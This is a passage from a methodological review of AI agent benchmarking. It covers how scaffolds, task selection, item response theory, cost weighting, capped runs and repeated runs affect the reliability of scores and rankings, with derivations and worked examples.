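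The scaffold mattered less in a more complete experiment. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The scaffold and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter of the variance in scores, and no scaffold was always best. The choice of scaffold still sometimes made a large difference. On questions about long patient histories, one Gemma model scored 0.49 with the ZeroClaw scaffold and 0.77 with Codex.

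Zhang and colleagues similarly found that switching between the four scaffolds supplied with TAU-bench changed one model's score by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking. They ran only 15 tasks, once each, so the largest change amounts to four more tasks passed under one scaffold than another, and some of it may be chance.

On safety tests, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and attributed about 59% of the variance to the interaction between model and benchmark. Reliability estimates ranged from 0 to 0.58 across its sensitivity analyses, and every interval included zero.

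### Reproducing a ranking without validating it

Hardy and colleagues also tested how few tasks would preserve HAL's overall ranking of models. They drew random tasks from each benchmark 500 times, gave every model the same ones, and compared the new ranking with the full one:

| Tasks per benchmark | Average ρ | Same model in first place | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 94% |
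| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 63% |

Hardy and colleagues warn that agreement with the full ranking, though it looks like strong support for subsets, even random ones, shows only that a subset keeps the full ranking's information. Each model's place in the full ranking also reflects the scaffolds people happened to run it with, and the subset keeps the same pairings. If a model ranks high because HAL tested it with a good scaffold, it will rank high on 30 tasks too.

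HAL's average scores had a mean τ of only 0.46 with four outside benchmarks, while model estimates adjusted for scaffold, task and benchmark had a mean τ of 0.79. A subset of tasks that reproduces HAL's averages almost perfectly would therefore agree with the outside benchmarks about as weakly as the full set does. The comparison is tentative, because each outside benchmark shared only six to 20 models with HAL and the interval for the difference included zero for all four.

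Task choice matters more for absolute scores than for rankings, because an easy subset inflates every score. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and they advise against relying on absolute scores from HAL at all. Better task selection could remove the error that comes from task difficulty, but not the error that comes from the scaffold.

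### Doubts about item response theory

Methods that choose tasks by Fisher information also depend on item response theory, and some researchers doubt that it suits language models. Noisy scores were already a concern with single-turn benchmarks. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied the variance of 13 such benchmarks using 280 models. A method such as *tinyBenchmarks* can closely match a benchmark's original scores even if those scores are unstable.

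Newer papers disagree about whether one ability is enough to explain models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one factor dominates because all these models learned mainly by predicting internet text. But in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%, and two of them, truthfulness and strictness in refusing requests, were almost unrelated. Even a high share for the first factor doesn't settle the question, because, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out, a statistical model that assumes one ability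 can't be used to detect whether that ability is a mix of several.

The HAL results give more direct evidence on agents. Model rankings on the SWE-bench subset and TAU-bench were almost unrelated (τ = 0.02), while those on CORE-Bench and TAU-bench agreed fairly well (τ = 0.58). It therefore seems doubtful that a single "agent ability" applies across benchmarks, although noise and different scaffolds also lower these correlations.

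On five of the nine benchmarks, the model × task variance was larger than the model variance, so models differed more in their strengths on particular tasks than in overall ability. These differences average out over hundreds of tasks, but less so over the 20 or 30 in a short adaptive test. The two-parameter model could account for some of them by giving tasks different discriminations.

Agent tasks may also violate the assumption of independent results. Several tasks can use bugs from the same code repository, and an agent that can't install the software will fail all of them. On single-turn benchmarks, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similarly worded questions in every benchmark it examined. But similar wording needn't produce dependent results. Li and colleagues found that, after accounting for ability, the remaining correlations between questions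 averaged close to zero, with about 1% of pairs above 0.20 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

Shared repositories could create stronger dependence than that. If 50 tasks come from ten repositories, five from each, and results within a repository have a remaining correlation of 0.2, the 50 tasks provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. The true standard error is then a third larger than the reported one.

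Small calibration samples are also a problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that precision depends mainly on the number of distinct models, not on repeated queries to the same model. For a task of average difficulty with a true discrimination of 1, calibrated on 24 reference agents whose abilities are known exactly and follow a standard normal distribution, the standard error is about 0.45 for the estimated difficulty and 0.54 for the estimated discrimination.

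If a task's true discrimination is 1, an unlucky estimate of 1.5 would make it look 2.25 times as informative as it is for an agent with even odds of solving it. An evaluator who picks the tasks that look most informative will pick many with inflated estimates. The reference agents used to make the estimates also have to resemble the new agents. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, warns that its estimates may not hold for larger models.

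### What to buy instead

Sceptics would spend the money on more scaffolds when the goal is to compare models. On GAIA, the variance shares imply that adding a second scaffold would raise the ceiling on reliability from 0.35 to 0.52. Running unlimited tasks with the same scaffold would add less than 0.01. An evaluator could pay for the second scaffold by running half as many tasks.

For claims about agentic work in general, Hardy and colleagues recommend using more benchmarks with fewer tasks from each. They project that spreading one benchmark's task budget over nine would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running every task. This is close to what supporters of subsets want, but the saving comes from covering more benchmarks and doesn't require clever task selection.

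The second way to spend the budget is to repair tasks and graders. The Harbor Index, a collection of agent tasks, started with more than 6,000 candidates from 54 benchmarks and kept 82 after filtering by difficulty, automated audits, human review and rounds of repair. ComtradeBench shows how much a repair can change results when both the scaffold and the grader are at fault. Hardy and colleagues haven't yet tested how much auditing improves reliability on ordinary benchmarks, so the benefit of this work is uncertain.

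The third is an occasional full run, preferably with several scaffolds. Reliability depends on which models are being compared, and Hardy and colleagues advise estimating it again as the models change. If new models become more alike and the model variance in the invented example falls from 1 to 0.25, the reliability of 50 tasks with one scaffold drops from 0.53 to 0.22. Ndzomga likewise recommends a full run after a large jump in model ability.

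## Whether weighting by cost changes what is measured

Choosing tasks by information per unit of cost favours cheap tasks, which tend to be short, so an evaluator can measure the wrong thing even with sound graders and several scaffolds. An agent that repairs small bugs well may still fail at projects that would take a person two days, and a test with few long tasks wouldn't reveal it. How serious this is depends on how closely a task's price follows its length and difficulty.

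### Human time, steps, difficulty and cost

Human completion time, the time a skilled person needs for a task, is a property of the task, as difficulty is, while steps and cost are properties of a single run and can change when the same agent tries again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run may be long because the agent made mistakes rather than because the task is hard. A run can also be expensive when its decisions are simple, as in Vending-Bench, where an agent uses more than 20 million tokens per run to manage a simulated vending machine.

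The best evidence on human time and difficulty comes from software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted the two-parameter model to results on these tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties with METR's recorded human times. The evidence on cost and steps comes from SWE-bench Verified. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* covers eight models with four runs per task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents.

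| Quantities compared | Tasks | Strength of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and the logarithm of human time | 170 METR tasks | R² = 0.81 |
| Experts' estimates of human time and tokens used | 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | τ = 0.32 |
| Share of agents that pass a task and steps taken | 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | ρ = −0.13 to −0.57, depending on the agent |

In Liu and colleagues' fit, each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. They also used the fit to predict human times on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from agents' results alone. The predictions were within a factor of two for 92% of the tasks that at least one model had solved, although R² was only 0.45.

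Human time is still an unreliable guide to how hard any one task is for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 SWE-bench tasks that none of 19 agents solved, even though each needs at most ten changed lines in one file and human annotators expected each to take less than an hour. The best agents found the right file every time, but usually patched the symptom instead of the cause.

The relationship between human time and difficulty isn't a straight line everywhere, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to METR's newer results, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but was close to linear in the logarithm of time outside that range. They also cite METR's finding that human time predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks.

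Human time is much less closely related to cost than to difficulty. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 6.7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the 55 tasks no agent solved, 11% of the benchmark, took 12.4% of the computing effort. On average, each took only about 15% more computing effort than the other tasks, though spending limits may have hidden part of the difference.

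### Failed runs and capped runs

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that they were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on two versions of SWE-bench, depending on the agent. For Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents, the difference ranged from 14% to 112%. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the ones that passed took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6).

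That comparison has its own flaw, because the agents that pass tend to be stronger and may check their work more. Repeated runs by one agent on one task avoid both problems. When *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* ranked each agent's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. So for a given agent and task, failing probably adds little to the cost of a run. The earlier example of a $1 pass and a $3 failure on the same task likely exaggerates the effect. An evaluator who adds cost for hard tasks and again for failures would count much of the same cost twice.

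Spending limits also distort the record. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* quotes figures from an early test of SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding agents, with the model GPT-4 Turbo. The limit was $4 per task, and solved tasks cost $1.59 on average. That average excludes failed tasks, some of which may have reached the limit. If an agent solved 20% of its tasks at that average cost and every failure cost $4, the average across all tasks would be $3.52, more than twice the figure for solved tasks.

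Agents often hit cost or step limits. In *SWE-smith* (2025), more than half of one agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified were runs that reached one of these limits, frequently before the agent had changed any source code. The recorded cost of such a run is censored, meaning it is only a lower bound on what the agent would have spent without the limit.

Censoring makes the costs of long and short tasks look more similar. For example, if two tasks have lognormal uncapped costs with medians of $3 and $12, and the natural log of each cost has a standard deviation of 1, their average costs are $4.95 and $19.78, a fourfold difference. With a $4 limit, the averages are $2.73 and $3.81, so the second task costs only 1.4 times as much as the first.

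The capped averages are right for an evaluator who will use the same $4 limit, because they reflect what the next runs will cost. They mislead someone who plans to raise the limit or who treats cost as a measure of how much work a task needs. A tight limit also weakens the preference for short tasks, but it does so by cutting off some long runs that might have succeeded.

Costs recorded with older agents may not apply to a stronger one, which might finish sooner or think for longer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared tasks that all eight models failed with tasks they all solved. The failed tasks used up to half a million more tokens with GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and about two million more with Kimi-K2. The number of extra tokens used on hard tasks therefore depends on the agent, and so does the cost of a given amount of working time. In *AgentTime* (2026), where the instructions told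 agents how long to work, the same 666 runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol model, $9,000 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra.

### How far the best task shifts

A short derivation shows how much cost weighting changes the choice of tasks. Let difficulty rise with the logarithm of human time t, as Liu and colleagues found, and let cost rise as a power of t:

b = β ln t and c = k·t^γ

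Here β is how fast tasks get harder as they get longer, and γ is how fast they get more expensive. With γ = 0.5, a task that takes a person four times as long costs twice as much to run. If discrimination is 1, information is p(1 − p), and the evaluator wants the t that maximises p(1 − p)/c. The same t maximises the logarithm of that ratio:

ln p + ln(1 − p) − γ ln t − ln k

When ln t increases by a small amount, p falls by βp(1 − p) times that amount. The first two terms together then change at the rate β(2p − 1), and the whole expression changes at the rate

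β(2p − 1) − γ

Setting this to zero gives the best chance of success:

p = (1 + γ/β) / 2

Without cost weighting, γ is effectively zero and the best task is one the agent passes half the time. The table shows how the best task changes as γ rises, for β = 1 and an agent that passes half the tasks that take a person three hours. The last column compares the best task with a three-hour task.

| γ/β | Best chance of success | Human time of the best task | Information per dollar |
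|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3 hours | 1.0 times |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1 hour | 1.3 times |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 26 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 0.9 | 95% | 9 minutes | 2.7 times |

At γ/β = 0.5, the evaluator runs tasks a third as long and gains only 30% more information per dollar. When γ/β is 1 or more, β(2p − 1) − γ is negative at every length, because 2p − 1 is always below 1. Shorter tasks then always give more information per dollar, so an evaluator who follows the rule picks the shortest task in the benchmark, however easy it is. A fixed charge per run, such as for setting up the sandbox, would weaken this preference, because very short tasks would then cost nearly as much as slightly longer ones. Higher discrimination also weakens it. For tasks with discrimination a, the chance of success that maximizes information per dollar is (1 + γ/(aβ))/2,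 which is closer to one half when a is large.

Two sources suggest that β is about 1. Liu and colleagues' factor of 2.26 implies β = 1/ln 2.26, or 1.23, for tasks with a discrimination of 1. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports from METR's data that the tasks an agent passes 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those it passes 50% of the time. An 80% pass rate is odds of four to one, which correspond to a difference of ln 4 between ability and difficulty. A fourfold difference in length is also a difference of ln 4 in log length, so β is about 1.

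None of these studies reports γ, and it probably differs between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the weak link between human time and tokens suggests a low value, so weighting by cost should only slightly change which tasks are chosen. On benchmarks whose tasks range from minutes to days, γ could be much higher. If the number of steps grows as the square root of human time and every call includes the whole transcript so far, total input grows roughly in proportion to human time, which gives γ = 1 even with discounts for cached input.

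The assumption of a straight line also matters. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range the slope β is close to zero and the rule always favours the cheapest task. This doesn't distort difficulty, because the tasks are about equally hard.

### When short tasks are a good substitute

If the same ability determines performance on short and long tasks, the shift toward shorter tasks does not change what is measured. The item response model accounts for these tasks being easier, and the evaluator gets a more precise estimate for the same money.

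Very easy tasks make the ability estimate more sensitive to faults in the harness. Suppose outages ruin 3% of runs and the evaluator's model doesn't allow for them. On tasks the agent would otherwise pass 95% of the time, the outages reduce its pass rate to about 92% and its estimated ability by 0.48 logits. On tasks it would otherwise pass half the time, they reduce the estimate by only 0.06 logits. An evaluator who runs mostly easy tasks should therefore check the logs of the few failures.

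The larger danger is that long tasks need skills that short ones barely test, such as planning or recovering from errors. *SWE-smith* compares an agent using the small model SWE-agent-LM-32B with one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tasks that both solved, they took similar numbers of steps, averaging 24.8 and 25.6 respectively. But more than a quarter of the small model's runs contained a repetitive sequence of at least ten actions, compared with less than 4% of Claude's. Such loops may matter little in a task of twenty steps but cause the agent to fail in one of several hundred.

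Suppose agents have one ability for short tasks and another for long ones, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of r between them. Even if an evaluator ran unlimited short tasks, the standard error for long-task ability would still be √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 for r = 0.9 and 0.60 for r = 0.8. With r = 0.9, the evaluator could reach the same precision with no short tasks and 17 long ones that the agent has an even chance of completing. With r = 0.8, seven would be enough. A small number of long tasks can therefore give a more precise estimate of long-task ability than any number of short ones, even when the two abilities are closely related.

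It is unclear how high this correlation is for agents. Liu and colleagues' high R² shows that longer METR tasks are harder, which would be true whether the tasks need one ability or two. Their model assumes a single ability, so it can't be used to estimate the correlation.

### The top of METR's scale

METR's suite is the clearest case of a benchmark where long tasks matter and are scarce. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model passes half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and states that estimating a horizon of t minutes accurately requires many tasks of about that length.

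The current version of METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only 31 of them have an estimated human time of eight hours or more, and that only five of those times come from people who completed the task. The other 26 are forecasts by the task's creator or someone familiar with it. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the times in the whole suite are expert estimates. The measured times are probably too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts.

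Models have now reached the end of this scale. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. The last model METR added to its chart was Claude Mythos, in May 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving out models with a horizon above 16 hours when it fits a trend.

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, 31 long tasks with even odds and a discrimination of 1 would give total information of 7.75 and a standard error of 0.36. With β = 1, that standard error corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in either direction in the horizon. The five tasks with measured times alone would give a factor of 2.4. If the evaluator weights by cost and γ is 0.75, the best tasks for this agent are about 2.3 hours long, so the evaluator would run few of the 31 long tasks. The reported horizon would then depend almost entirely on extending the line from shorter tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian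 see no reason to assume that the line stays straight for longer ones.

Poor estimates of human time matter less to an evaluator who only wants to compare agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that abilities from their item response model, rescaled but not converted into hours, almost exactly matched the horizons on METR's chart. The evaluator could report those abilities without converting them into hours. But calibrating the difficulty of long tasks still requires running agents on them.

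### Ways to keep long tasks in the test

One remedy is to divide the budget between short and long tasks in advance, then choose tasks within each group by information per unit of cost. Suppose the evaluator has $200 to spend. Short tasks cost $1 each and the agent passes 75% of them, while long tasks cost $10 each and the agent passes 50%. Both kinds of task have a discrimination of 1.

| Tasks run | Error for short tasks | Error for long tasks, r = 0.9 | Error for long tasks, r = 0.6 |
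|---|---|---|---|
| 200 short | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 100 short and 10 long | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The quota reduces precision somewhat on short tasks, but it reduces the error for long tasks. The reduction in error is moderate if the two abilities are closely related and large if they aren't.

Quotas by length are untested. The nearest evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, whose errors more than quadrupled without their quotas by difficulty. Quotas by length would also need enough long tasks, and experts rated only three of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at over four hours. For benchmarks without human completion times, Liu and colleagues' method could estimate rough ones from past results. But it infers time from difficulty, so it would put a short task that is hard for every agent in the long group.

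A second remedy is to include a separate ability for long tasks in the item response model. The evaluator could then keep the cost rule and apply it to whichever ability matters most. If the aim is to predict results on long tasks, the value of another short task falls towards zero once short-task ability is well known, so the rule would start to pick long ones. Krumdick and colleagues selected single-turn questions in this way, but even for questions, the evidence on whether extra abilities help is mixed. Such a model would be hard to fit to METR's suite, where 31 tasks would have to define the long-task ability, and none of these studies tests one with agents.

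A simpler remedy is to require a minimum number of long runs, say ten, and compare the results with the model's predictions from the short tasks. If the model predicts a 50% chance of passing each long run, the agent should pass about five. It would pass two or fewer by chance only 5% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to run more long tasks. But ten runs would miss a large gap about half the time. If the agent's long-task ability is one unit lower than its short-task ability, it will pass two or fewer only 47% of the time. This remedy is also untested on agents.

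The last option is to model success and cost together. Evaluators could adapt the lognormal model of exam response times to the cost of a run, with terms for the agent, the task and how steeply that agent's costs rise with difficulty. The differences between GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 suggest that the last term is necessary. For a run that hit its cost limit, the model would use the probability that the cost exceeds the limit, instead of treating the limit as the true cost. If six of ten runs on a task stopped at a $4 limit, the model would put the median cost above $4.

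Censored models like this are standard in statistics but untested for choosing agent tasks. They would correct the estimated costs of long tasks without ensuring that those tasks stay in the test. Accurate estimates could even exclude more of them, because a task that seemed to cost $4 under the old limit may turn out to cost $20 without it.

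## Whether to repeat runs or add distinct tasks

After choosing the tasks for a test, an evaluator still has to decide how often to run each one. A budget of 100 runs could cover one run on each of 100 tasks or five runs on each of 20. For measuring an average score, adding new tasks almost always reduces the error more than repeating runs, even though the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

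### Why the same agent passes and fails the same task

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. At temperature 0 it should give the same answer every time, but rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

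*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent at temperature 0, in which the task was to add a method to a class in Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run set out to search for the class and the other to check Django's source code. The first run looked only in the file where it expected to find the class, put the method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

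Factors other than the model also make results vary between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous instructions, slow or rate-limited web services, timeouts, retries and graders that accept approximate matches. In *BuildBench* (2025), where agents compile open-source software, an agent could retrieve different documentation on each run and so follow different instructions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a less visible variation, in which agents call the same tools in the same order but pass them different values.

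Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluator is measuring. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

### How much results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

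Scores on a single task vary much more between runs than averages over 500 tasks do. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which gives partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. The variation is often concentrated in a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) ran every task three times at temperature 0 in a simulated environment with fixed random seeds. Eight tasks produced most of the variation, and the other 25 gave nearly the same result every time. Agents also differ in how consistent they are. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome on all three runs for 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models.

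### The variance of an average score

Let pᵢ be an agent's chance of passing task i. Two quantities determine the error in the agent's average score: σ_T², the variance of pᵢ across tasks, and σ_e², the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures the noise in a single run.

If the evaluator runs a task r times, the noise in that task's average shrinks to σ_e²/r. The spread between tasks stays the same, because repeating a task doesn't show how the agent would do on others. Each task's average therefore has variance σ_T² + σ_e²/r, and averaging over n randomly chosen tasks divides this by n:

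variance of the mean score = σ_T²/n + σ_e²/(nr)

When the total number of runs, nr, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when n is as large as possible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this two-term split to language models, and Mustahsan and colleagues use it to recommend adding tasks until none are left.

Here are three ways to spend 100 runs when σ_T² is 0.17 and σ_e² is 0.08:

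| Tasks | Runs per task | Task term | Noise term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0034 | 0.0008 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0008 | 0.096 |

Running 20 tasks five times nearly doubles the error. These variances are realistic for agents. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, using the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Over 500 tasks, that implies a σ_e² of about 0.06 and leaves about 0.17 for σ_T².

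Mustahsan and colleagues measured the two parts more directly by running each GAIA question 64 times on two models with web search. In the table, σ_e² is derived from their other figures.

| GAIA level | Model | Pass rate | σ_T² | σ_e² | Share of variance between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
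| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The last column is the intraclass correlation, which Mustahsan and colleagues want evaluators to report alongside accuracy. GPT-4o's value is only 0.30 because it failed nearly all of those questions, so its scores hardly differed from one question to another. Mustahsan and colleagues read the value as a sign that the agent is inconsistent, but its run-to-run noise on those questions is the lowest in the table.

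### When a task costs money to set up

The argument for single runs assumes that a new task costs no more than a repeat. If each task has a set-up cost s and each run costs c, a budget B pays for n = B/(s + rc) tasks. The variance becomes

(σ_T² + σ_e²/r)(s + rc)/B

After multiplying out, the only terms that depend on r are σ_T²·rc and σ_e²·s/r. Their sum is smallest when

r = √((σ_e²/σ_T²)(s/c))

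With the variances in the example, this is 0.69√(s/c). Since r has to be a whole number, two runs per task are better than one only if setting up a task costs more than 4.25 times as much as running it.

For an existing benchmark, set-up usually costs little. The cost of a fresh sandbox for every run belongs in c, not s. Set-up costs more for someone who writes new tasks. If a task costs $500 to write and check and $2 to run, the best number of runs is about 11. If the evaluator will use the task on 25 agents, its set-up cost falls to $20 per agent and the best number of runs falls to two.

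Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same rule and apply it to single-turn coding problems. They put σ_e²/σ_T² at 0.28, so five runs per problem would be best only if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a model's answer. A rough choice of the number of runs does little harm. If a problem cost a tenth of that, five runs would widen the confidence interval by only 9% compared with the best number of runs.

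### When one benchmark is the target

So far the target has been the agent's average score on all tasks of a certain kind. Someone trying to reproduce a leaderboard wants its expected score on one particular set of N tasks. With n of them chosen at random, the variance is approximately

(1 − n/N)·σ_T²/n + σ_e²/(nr)

The first term now falls to zero once the evaluator has run every task. Until then, a new task is still better than a repeat, and afterward only repeats can reduce the error. The table uses the same variances and a benchmark of 500 tasks.

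| Runs | Error for new tasks of the same kind | Error for these 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks once | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 500 tasks once | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 500 tasks twice | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 500 tasks five times | 0.019 | 0.006 |

Five runs per task more than halve the error for the benchmark itself but barely improve the estimate for new tasks. Anyone publishing an error bar should state which of the two it describes.

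One run per task also doesn't let the evaluator tell how precise the score is. If an agent would get the same result on every repeat, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but the data can't show this. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore run every task once and repeat a random subset. On LiveCodeBench, a set of single-turn coding questions, they had a budget of 1,100 answers for 880 tasks, so they repeated 220. They were estimating the average score over five planned answers per task, or 4,400 in total. Their method gave narrower 95% intervals than drawing 1,100 of those answers at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

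An evaluator can roughly estimate σ_e² from the same data by taking half the share of repeated tasks whose two results disagree. If 35 of 220 disagree, the estimate is about 0.08.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Giving two agents the same tasks removes much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks, as it does with a fixed subset. Let C be the covariance between their chances of success across tasks. If both agents have the same σ_T² and σ_e², the difference between their scores has variance

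2(σ_T² − C)/n + 2σ_e²/(nr)

Running both agents on the same tasks shrinks the first term but not the second, because one agent's luck on a run is independent of the other's. In the table below, the agents' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9, so C is 0.153.

| Runs per agent | Error in one score | Error in the difference, separate tasks | Error in the difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
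| 100 tasks once | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.044 |
| 20 tasks five times | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.057 |
| 100 tasks five times | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.026 |

With 100 runs per agent, running 100 tasks once is still better than running 20 tasks five times, but the penalty for repeating is much smaller. If the benchmark has only 100 tasks, four more passes through it cut the error in the difference by 42%, compared with 14% for one agent's score. Repeats also become worthwhile at a much lower set-up cost. Two runs per task are better than one when s is more than 0.43 times c.

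*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the error in such comparisons, though most of the evidence comes from single-turn questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest significant gap is typically 11 points without pairing the models' results by question, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per question. For two versions of a coding agent trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from run-to-run noise. Averaging results over five successive training checkpoints raised the difference between the versions from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Agents from different developers are less alike, so repeats would help less when comparing them.

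Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level in their data, detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes nine passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. At the June 2026 price of at least $715 a pass, nine passes cost about $6,400 per agent and 36 cost about $26,000. These figures account for noise on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not for uncertainty about how the agents would perform on other tasks.

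Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two agents that have each run every task once. The test uses only the tasks where the agents' results differ. If agent A passes 30 tasks that B fails, and B passes 18 that A fails, the test statistic is (|30 − 18| − 1)²/48, or 2.5. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so A's lead of 12 tasks could easily be luck.

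### Two studies of repetition

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least two runs per problem, which seems at first to contradict the preference for new tasks. The study tested eight language models on 105 single-turn maths problems, three times each, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. In 10 of 12 cases, the ranking from a single run reversed the order of at least one pair of models compared with the ranking from all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

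The paired formula explains much of this. All the models answered the same problems, so changes in their order from run to run come from noise, which repeats reduce. The standard is also strict, since eight models form 28 pairs and reversing even one counts. The extra runs didn't change whether any difference was significant, so the reversals apparently involved nearly tied models. Each run is also part of the three-run ranking used as the correct answer, which makes two runs look better than they would against an independent ranking.

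The study's precision figures are harder to explain, because the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three. With the study's average intraclass correlation of 0.68, the formula predicts a fall of 11% when the results are generalized to new problems and 42% when they apply only to these 105. The team didn't compare repeats with running 315 different problems once each, which would have reduced the error for new problems by 42%.

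Zhou and colleagues' study fits the derivation better. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems with each of two prompts, for 15,840 graded answers. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the most variable model. Even with five runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

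They used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one could make repeats more useful. Agents may also vary more between runs. The same calculation for the GAIA results gives 12% to 45%, although the 45% is for GPT-4o on questions it almost always failed.

### Reliability and rare behaviour

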